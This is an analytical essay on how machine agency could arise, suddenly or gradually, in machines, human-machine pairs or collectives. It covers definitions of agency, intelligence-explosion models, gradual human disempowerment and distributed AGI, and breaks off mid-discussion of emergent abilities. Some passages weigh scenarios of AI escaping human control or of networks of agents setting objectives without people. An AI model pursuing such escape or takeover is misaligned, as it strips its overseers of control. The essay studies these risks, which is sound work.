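# Sudden or Gradual Emergence of Machine Agency through Human-Machine Coupling and Collective Intelligence

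## What would make a machine, or a group of people and machines, an agent?

Machine agency is the capacity of a machine to act towards goals, as opposed to merely running. Philosophers and engineers have long disputed whether machines can have agency, as people and cats do, or lack it, as rocks do. The dispute has become practical now that companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that plan and carry out whole tasks. Part of it is about whether machines would become agents suddenly, when some underlying quantity passes a threshold, or gradually. Another part is about whether the agent would be a machine on its own, a person and a machine in such close and lasting contact that each shapes what the other does, or a large group of people and machines that solves problems beyond any one member. In writing on the subject, emergence means that a whole has a property that none of its parts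 has alone.

We have to define agency before we can say when or where it has emerged. A workable definition is the capacity of a bounded system to act from within itself towards goals and to adjust its actions to reach them. Almost every term in this definition is disputed.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The modern discussion begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow sought to recover the word "purpose" for science without supposing that a future event can cause a present one. The idea came out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried and failed to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there.

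On their account, an object behaves purposefully when one can interpret its behaviour as directed to a final condition, such as contact with a target. They conceded that this is vague but denied that it includes every machine. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands move towards no final condition. Purpose is not intrinsic to how a gun works either, since somebody can fire it at random, but it is intrinsic to how a target-seeking torpedo works.

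What guides the torpedo is feedback, an arrangement in which a system's output returns as part of its input. Positive feedback adds to the original signal and amplifies it. In negative feedback, the margin of error between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. All purposeful behaviour, the three authors proposed, requires negative feedback. (They strained their own rule a little. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for any correction on the way, and their classification still has a place for it among purposeful acts.)

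The household thermostat has since become the stock example of negative feedback, though it does not appear in Rosenblueth and colleagues' essay. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the error is 2 degrees, so the switch closes and the boiler runs. When the room reaches 20, the error is zero and the switch opens. If the wiring were reversed, so that the boiler ran when the room was too hot, the same parts would produce positive feedback and the room would keep getting hotter. Delay causes trouble even when the wiring is right, because the radiators stay warm after the boiler stops and the room overshoots. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a severe case in which a machine chasing a moving light turns too far, receives a stronger signal to turn back, turns too far again, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compared it to a patient with disease of the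 cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water towards the mouth.

Thermostat and room are coupled, which is to say that there is a lasting two-way connection between them and each one's behaviour continuously shapes the other's. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, wrote coupling as a pair of equations, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment:

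dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

A system and its environment each affect how the other changes. The equations that describe this are symmetrical, so they give no basis for calling a thermostat, rather than the room, the agent. Feedback and coupling may be necessary for agency, but something more is needed to distinguish the agent from its environment.

### Four conditions and a thermostat

Barandiaran and colleagues added three more requirements. The system must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be the active source of its interaction with them, and it must regulate that interaction according to a norm, so that it can succeed or fail. For the second requirement they added a third equation, Δp = H(S), where p stands for some of the conditions of the coupling, which the system changes at certain moments. In their example, a person who dives off a cliff and a person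 who falls off it obey the same physics once in the air, but the diver made the muscle movements that turned standing into falling.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) split the requirement of a norm in two, which gives four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its choice of actions to that goal. They work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward, and they conclude that agency is not a fixed, measurable property of a system. Judging whether a system meets any of the four conditions requires a prior commitment, and these commitments together form what they call a reference frame. A thermostat, for example, can meet or fail each condition depending on the frame.

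| Condition | A frame in which the thermostat passes | A frame in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The casing separates the device from the room | Sensor, boiler and householder form one loop, and the casing is an arbitrary cut through it |
| Source of action | The switch closes by the device's own mechanism | The temperature of the room makes the switch close |
| Goal | "Keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts what it does | The 20 degrees belongs to the householder |
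| Adaptive action | Its output changes with the temperature | The rule that links temperature to output never changes |

The general arguments are similar. Niels Bohr's example was a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings depending on the activity. In a formal causal model, whether something is the source of its own behaviour depends on which variables the modeller chose to include, even though a bird flapping its wings seems a good candidate and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball a poor one. Goals are even harder to settle, because every pattern of behaviour fits some goal, and a rule that awards zero reward to everything is consistent with every pattern. A broken thermostat could be said to have the goal of producing whatever output it is stuck at, or a rock the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires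 a further principle, which is itself part of the frame. Abel and colleagues present these arguments as philosophy, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued that a genuine agent must draw its own boundary. If an observer has to draw it, somebody must then explain what makes the observer an individual, and so on without end. Their model is the living cell, which builds the membrane that separates it from the pond. The cell also has a norm, since conditions are good or bad for it depending on whether they help keep it from falling apart. They sorted cases by whether a system has its own boundary, produces its own activity, and acts according to its own norm. A gas has no boundary except its container. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a boundary and a norm, but the mother does the work. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease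 comes from within the person but follows no norm. A bacterium that uses its own metabolism to swim towards food meets every condition. A thermostat does not, because the manufacturer supplied its boundary and the householder its norm, and they thought that most talk of robots as agents similarly relies on boundaries and norms supplied from outside. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, keeps this view and traces agency from self-sustaining protocells up to human beings.

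They did not restrict agency to living things, so the example of the cell does not rule out machines. But a program that pursued somebody else's goal across a thousand computers for a month would fail their standard if nothing in it worked to keep the program going. That seems too strict for anyone concerned with what machines will do. Frame-dependence is also less damaging to the idea of agency than it sounds. Speed is relative to a frame too, and speed limits can still be enforced. But the frame has to stay the same throughout the analysis. Somebody who finds no agent in the thermostat alone, then finds one in the thermostat and householder together, has changed the frame and has not watched agency emerge.

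### The intentional stance

One way to choose a frame is to ask which description predicts best. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies of prediction. The physical stance is to work out what a thing will do from its constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore its constitution and assume it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

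The intentional strategy works on people nearly all the time and on chess computers very well. Dennett also applied it to simpler systems, such as a clam that keeps its shell shut when it believes there is danger, or a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. He maintained that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Belief is not a fiction on this view, because whether the strategy succeeds with a given system is an objective matter, even though only someone who adopts the strategy can see the pattern it picks out. Astrology is also a strategy of prediction, but it fails, so there are no astrological systems.

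Many readers have balked at the idea that a thermostat has beliefs and wants. Bennett (1993) gave them a reason in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, arguing that such talk is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical, one stimulus and one movement explain everything it does, and "it wants food" adds nothing. But when an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, its movements share only a tendency to bring it food. Saying that it wants food then lets an observer predict that it will go after a rabbit without knowing how. The thermostat is like the sea creature. An AI system that meets a locked file, looks for a copy, fails, and writes to a colleague for the password is closer to the animal that hunts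 rabbits. Bennett treated the condition as a matter of degree, with some things not meeting it at all, and that seems right.

### A test and a measure

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that is closer to an experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm meets this definition if it would change its price on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it does not meet the definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

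Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then reverses the odds on the cheese and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, its rule depends on the effects of its moves, and it passes the test. Changing the odds for only a single trial would show nothing, because the mouse could not have known about the change.

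A thermostat alone fails the test of whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If the heater were altered so that it cooled, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent but the frozen trained policy generally does not. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

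Whether current AI agents adapt depends on what counts as adaptation, which was also the fourth difficulty with the thermostat. Most of these agents run on a large language model, a network trained to predict text. The model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, but the agent can read in an error message that a command no longer works and choose another. That could be a new policy or the old policy responding to a new input.

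The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One starts with a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function that scores outcomes. For every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, one then constructs the most random policy that achieves that average score, so that the model assumes a goal and a degree of skill and nothing else. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these models, less the accuracy of blind guessing. For a single decision among n options:

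MEG = max over π′ of the average of [ log π′(D | O) − log(1/n) ]

Here D is the system's choice, O is what it has observed, π′ ranges over the model policies, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. If there are several decisions, the formula sums their terms.

In a simple example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right, with equal chance, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's choices (in natural logarithms) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Blind guessing between two options gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always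 fled the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could be added to distinguish the two cases. They also prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

By the same calculation, a working thermostat scores the full 0.69 for the goal of a steady 20 degrees, because it always takes the better of two options. It still fails the causal test, in which Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the boiler behaved differently. The measure covers only what a system does while the boiler works as usual. A high score is therefore weak evidence of agency until somebody has changed the circumstances and observed the system again.

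### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such number measures an objective property. Their simplest objection is that the same movements fit goals described at different levels of detail. The mouse might want cheese, this particular cheese, the protein in it, or an end to hunger, and the mathematics gives no way to choose among these. In another of their cases, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, so random and optimal behaviour look alike. They also doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance.

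The black hole example is a weak objection because the formula gives 0 when every move has the same value, which is the right answer. The experiment is also weak evidence, since it used two artificial tasks and examined raw weights, whereas the criticised work examined the activity of running networks. The objection about detail is sound, but it is another case of frame-dependence, and it doesn't rule out comparisons. Once the goal and the description are fixed, we can still ask whether one system pursues that goal more than another does, or more this year than last. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful where their assumptions fit.

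Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases poses a more serious problem for MEG, the best formal measure of goal-directedness. Two mice on the grid watch each other and compete for the cheese. What one mouse should do depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. MEG assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that does not reason about it. Methods from game theory can handle two reasoners, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG therefore stops working when people and machines are closely coupled and respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating many interacting agents and watching for persistence, sensitivity to norms and intervention in the course of events, without first deciding what goal any agent has.

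### Autonomy, intelligence and consciousness

In engineering, autonomy is how long and how widely a system acts without human intervention. It is easy to confuse with agency, partly because biologists use the word differently. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, call a cell autonomous because it maintains itself and sets its own norms. A clock has a great deal of autonomy in the engineering sense but almost no agency, while a chess program that must ask permission before every move has agency but little autonomy.

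Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat autonomy as one of seven capacities that make up a system's profile as an agent. The others are representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, and learning from error. Each comes in degrees. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef ranks low on this profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. Defining agency by such a profile allows it to emerge piecemeal, which an all-or-nothing list of conditions rules out in advance.

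Intelligence is more loosely related to agency. A system that predicts the structure of proteins solves a very hard problem but takes no action beyond the prediction, and the larva acts without being able to plan. Chai and Railton nonetheless expect intelligence and agency to grow together, because acting is a way of learning. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, and it improved as its makers removed human input. Abel and colleagues regard it as an open question whether intelligence requires agency or agency requires intelligence.

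None of the conditions, tests and capacities above mentions conscious experience. The bacterium meets the strictest of the definitions, yet few people would credit it with an inner life. Calling a machine an agent describes what it does and what it would do in other circumstances, and leaves open whether it is conscious.

### Three candidates

As the example of Bohr's stick showed, an agent's boundary need not be the boundary of a body. An agent involving a machine could be the machine alone, the machine together with the person who works with it, or a whole group. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk applies the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues to the two larger units and argues that this kind of account can show them to be autonomous agents, while an account based on intentions cannot. Chai and Railton also accept that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent.

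Not every group with surprising behaviour is an agent. If a heater set to 22 degrees shares a room with an air conditioner set to 18, they will work against each other day and night. Each device is a sound negative feedback system, and neither would waste electricity this way alone. The waste is emergent, but it is nobody's goal, and the pair will not adjust when the price of electricity rises.

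## By what routes has machine agency been expected to arise?

One of the earliest detailed forecasts concerned a person and a computer working as a unit. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would be coupled as tightly as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, and neither species can survive without the other.

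Licklider wanted to improve on two existing arrangements. In the older one, a machine extends the operator's arm or eye and the operator supplies all the initiative. In the newer one, engineers had tried to automate a large control system, fallen short, and left people to do the rest. Symbiosis required two unlike partners, each good at what the other did badly. As evidence, Licklider offered a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once took several hours to convert six sets of measurements to a common form and then a few seconds to compare them. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but a computer could clearly do the clerical work.

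In the partnership Licklider described, the person sets the goals, frames the hypotheses and judges the results, while the computer does the routine work in between. All the agency stays with the person. But Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected symbiosis to be a passing stage. A study group working for the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He was willing to concede that machines would do most of the thinking by themselves after that.

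He did not explain how the handover would happen, and one of his remarks makes it hard to say when it would occur. He thought the contributions of person and machine would often blend so completely that nobody could neatly separate them, which would also make it hard to tell who had set the goal. He replied that some contributions, including goals, would remain separable. His forecast also depends on people and computers remaining different from each other. The interim would end if teams of people and computers came to do no better than computers alone.

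### Vinge's four routes and the global brain

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, proposed a much more abrupt change. He used "singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and old models of the future stop working. He saw four ways to get there. Computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence. Large networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain, which would involve no machine agent.

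The second and third routes are forms of what Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought them much easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human one. He also thought they were already under way, unnoticed, and guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks in any written intelligence test. But he expected this gradual progress to end in a runaway, with greater-than-human intelligence creating still greater intelligence in even less time. The trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, and if computers were embedded everywhere by then, it might seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken up.

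"Waking up" can mean becoming conscious, becoming very capable or starting to pursue goals, and Vinge did not distinguish these meanings. He used intelligence as his measure and inferred agency from it, because he thought a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The inference is weak, as the example of protein prediction showed. His argument from competition is better. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first, and that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestrained rival. Competition therefore gives people a reason to build agents, whether or not intelligence leads to agency by itself.

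Vinge said his prediction would fail if people could not automate the design of better hardware. Hardware performance would then level off, leaving powerful computers but no runaway. He also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, and others turned the idea of an awakening network into a theory of a "global brain", in which people and computers worldwide act like the nerve cells of one distributed intelligence. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed that the World Wide Web should strengthen links that users often followed, much as a brain strengthens connections it often uses. The web would then learn from its users without anyone directing it. This route is gradual, and its main premise is that many minds become one when they exchange information on a large enough scale.

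Unlike nerve cells, however, the members of a global brain would have goals of their own, which would often conflict. A defender of the analogy could reply that the parts of a human brain also compete and that nobody designed its goals either. To test for a collective agent, one could look for an outcome that the network kept restoring after disturbances, even though no member was working toward it. If the web only got better at bringing people what they were looking for, it would show collective intelligence but not collective agency.

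### AI that improves AI

Vinge took his idea of a runaway from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and so cause an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) restates the argument for a time when AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who work at two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

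Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances in AI into months or less. They focus on software, because a better program can join in the research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and make. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they amount to a larger research workforce, which produces better AI systems and so enlarges the workforce again. To estimate the size of this workforce, they start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so the same computers could do the work of some 20 million researchers. They say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

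A large workforce does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas get harder to find. The model they use for this is a standard one from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that they may duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). They write r for the ratio λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each improvement speeds up the next, and slows when r is below 1.

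Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

The result is fragile. The 90 per cent intervals around two of the three estimates extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. If we swap the two exponents, r is 0.72 and each doubling takes 31 per cent longer than the last, so the loop slows down. The data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues say that this would make their r too high, but they also list reasons why it might be too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial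 training.

The time each loop takes is another problem. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a definite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in this way. In the calculation above, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can keep improving a model they have already trained, and that more efficient training takes less time. They do not know how much either would help.

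Tasks that AI cannot do are a further obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes getting more research out of the same computers from enlarging the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. Gains in capability would remove these bottlenecks one at a time. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes them, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

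They do not claim that an explosion has begun. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they estimate that current productivity gains are too small to start one. Their argument would be much weaker if a laboratory automated nearly all of its research, kept its computing power fixed, and found that each doubling took longer than the last. A finding that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs would also weaken it greatly, since on the limited data available that would rule out an explosion through software alone.

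The equation has no term for goals. People could in principle choose the direction of research throughout, and in August 2026 they still selected the goals and checked the results, according to *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026). But a system that does research unaided has to plan, notice failure and try something else, so it would already be an agent to some degree before any explosion started. The explosion would multiply such agents and make them more capable. They would not necessarily escape human control, but Chan and colleagues treat that as a risk that an explosion would increase.

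### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of events without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. Firms make what consumers want because consumers have money, which most of them get by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

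If AI does the work, institutions no longer depend on people to do it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich for a time while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, but in the extreme might be unable to afford land, energy or food.

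They offer no timetable, and their scenario does not require a sudden jump in what AI can do. They write that the effect could come about without any "agentic action by AIs", through people and institutions following local incentives. Systems with no more agency than a thermostat could displace human influence if people relied on them for enough decisions. Evidence that people are losing influence is therefore not in itself evidence that machines have become agents.

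Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the scenario is positive. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without effective resistance, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them, and such resistance would act as negative feedback. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They expect resistance, but they also expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not, and they regard taxes and compulsory human oversight as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. The two sides disagree about whether competition is stronger than politics, and neither has measured that. Jedlička is right that a forecast without opposition is incomplete, but he does not show that the opposition would win. He also suggests that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social break,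 which he calls a social singularity, so even a slow technical change could have sudden political effects.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring progress towards this scenario by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money they spend unsupervised, and labour's share of national income, which in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI could do most jobs and these figures hardly moved for many years, that would count against the theory. A collapse in wages that left voters' political influence intact would also count against it, because the theory depends on a link between people's economic importance and their political influence.

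### General ability from many parts

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system. In the paper's example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent divides up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. With enough specialists, and common protocols that let them find and instruct one another, such a network might be able to do everything a person can.

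Tomašev, Osindero and three colleagues at Google DeepMind base their expectation partly on economics. They argue that the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market in specialist models develops. Its pace depends on the cost of fitting agents into existing work, and high costs would keep the network sparse. If costs are lower, skills might accumulate slowly, or a better program for distributing tasks might suddenly make existing agents far more capable as a group. They admit that there might be no clear moment of arrival.

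The argument relies heavily on individual models remaining uneven in ability, and this premise has weakened. When the paper appeared in December 2025, most models could not manage software tasks that took a person more than about three hours. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, the best systems were completing research tasks that take experts hours to days. Tomašev and colleagues can answer that specialists will still be cheaper. That is a good reason to expect networks to last, but a poor reason to expect general ability to appear in a network first, because a single model could match the best network on a wide range of tasks and still cost more to run.

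Tomašev and colleagues' proposal covers two kinds of group. In the first, which bears on agency, agents might form something like a company, with aims and a view of the world that differ from those of its members. In the second, which does not, they might trade as people do in financial markets, where prices combine what thousands of participants know but the market has no aims of its own. The proposal would even include a network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs, provided that the network alone set the objectives. This would reverse Licklider's division of labour, in which people set the goals and computers do the routine work.

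Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, so the idea of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. Primates became more intelligent as their groups became larger, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not know what they did for the economy. They expect the next stage to consist of billions of people and far more AI agents in shifting combinations, with intelligence growing like a city, and they think this stage has already started.

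Evans and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from single models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, produce what resembles a debate, in which different voices question and correct one another. Nobody trained them to do this, but training that rewarded only correct answers made such exchanges more common. The group also reports that strengthening this pattern improved accuracy on hard problems.

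The finding does not settle the matter, because one network wrote every voice in the debate, which is still compatible with the single-mind picture that Evans and colleagues reject. Chan and colleagues do not quite defend that picture either, since the explosion they describe would come from a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers. Evans and colleagues could reply that this concedes their point, and that organising so many agents would take institutions as well as computing power. Their thesis would be weaker if models reasoned equally well with the internal debate suppressed, or if a single agent regularly beat well-organised groups that used the same amount of computing.

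This thesis is mostly about intelligence. Evans and colleagues do call combinations of people and AI "composite actors" and compare them to corporations, which act in ways that no member fully controls. But they do not test whether any such combination pursues a goal of its own. A collective can grow for centuries without having such a goal, as a city can.

### One evolutionary individual

Biology has a stricter idea of how two things become one. Several times in the history of life, independent units have joined into a larger one, and natural selection has then acted on the whole. All animal and plant cells, for example, descend from a union of two microbes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that people and AI could go through such a transition, and that it could happen soon. The crucial requirement is inheritance. If AI affects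 how well people survive and reproduce, and children receive copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices, then selection can act on the person and device as a pair.

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg presented a broader version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces their opening paragraphs, which describe an AI spread through the world's institutions that learns from humanity and in turn shapes it. Competition would favour whatever integrated and persisted best. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledged that the idea is speculative. The speed of such a transition is hard to estimate, because algorithms can be copied in seconds but human generations take decades. It would need many rounds of selection, unless competition between whole cultures brought it about faster.

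The worldwide AI that Rainey and Hochberg ask readers to imagine does not reproduce, which is a difficulty for their proposal. Selection requires a population whose members differ and leave descendants that resemble them, and there is only one worldwide AI. Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, accepts in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Rainey had already suggested that customs and surroundings can get round the problem by supplying the inheritance from outside. A rule that every child's device starts with the algorithms of the child's parents would be enough.

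Companies now supply much the same model to millions of customers and replace it every few months. If that continues, a child's AI will resemble the neighbours' AI as closely as it resembles the parents', and there will be hardly any inherited difference for selection to act on. If this pattern lasted a generation, it would be strong evidence against the proposal. Clear evidence for the proposal may be harder to get. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the collection Rainey contributed to in 2023, raises the difficulty that people would have to recognise a higher-level organism while being parts of it.

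Even a successful transition might not produce an agent. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would turn an evolutionary individual into a cognitive one. Selection could favour certain families and their AI as units even if every decision still came from a person or a program alone. Selection may also act on a lichen as a unit, although this partnership of fungus and alga makes no decisions.

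## When is a change sudden, and when does it only look sudden?

Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence might look as if all our artefacts had woken up at once. It might look that way even if the machines had been improving steadily for decades. Forecasts of sudden machine agency are hard to test partly because four things can change suddenly, and a sudden change in one doesn't imply a sudden change in the others.

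Suppose a company uses a program to handle its suppliers' invoices. An update might enable the program to write to a supplier about a missing figure, which it could not do at all before. That would be a jump in the mechanism, meaning what the system does and how it does it. If the program improves slowly but the company counts only the months without a single mistake, its record might go from dismal to nearly perfect within a year, and the jump would be in the measure. The manager might also decide one Monday to let the program pay bills under 500 dollars without asking, which changes its permission but not the program itself. Finally, the directors might be shocked when an auditor discovers that the program has been paying bills for three years, though only their awareness of it has changed suddenly.

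The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was largely a jump in public attention to language models. *Emergence* (2025), which traces the idea of emergence from physics to computer science, describes how these models suddenly seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away. But OpenAI had published GPT-3, an earlier model of the same kind, in 2020, and researchers had been writing about the unexpected abilities of such models for months before ChatGPT came out.

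"Sudden" can also mean fast or steep. A change is fast if it leaves people little time to react, and steep if a small change in some underlying quantity, such as model size, causes a large change in behaviour. A steep change can be slow, because the underlying quantity may take years to cross the range where behaviour changes. A forecast of sudden agency is testable only if it specifies what will change abruptly and whether that change is measured against time or another quantity, such as model size.

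### A task of 100 steps

A measure can jump even when the underlying mechanism changes gradually. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^100.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps done correctly | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.6% |
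| 0.99 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 90% |

Someone who graded each step would report a slow rise in accuracy from 95 to 99.9 percent, while someone who graded only finished tasks would report that an ability had appeared almost all at once. Even the rise in accuracy looks larger if one counts mistakes, which fall by a factor of 50. The longest task that the system finishes at least half the time also grows, from 13 steps at 95 percent accuracy to 68 at 99 percent and 692 at 99.9 percent. Researchers measure something similar, in hours of human work, when they estimate the time horizons of AI agents.

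Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly, because their steps are not independent. An agent that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and one wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything that follows. But the general point still holds, and the jump is real for a customer who needs the whole task done. That customer is right to look at the last column. No sensible firm would give an agent a job it fails 99 times in 100, but many would give it one it completes nine times in ten. A smooth improvement in the mechanism can therefore produce a jump in measured success, which in turn leads to a jump in what firms allow the agent to do.

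### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to an argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better. These tasks included reasoning in several steps and translating after seeing only a few samples.

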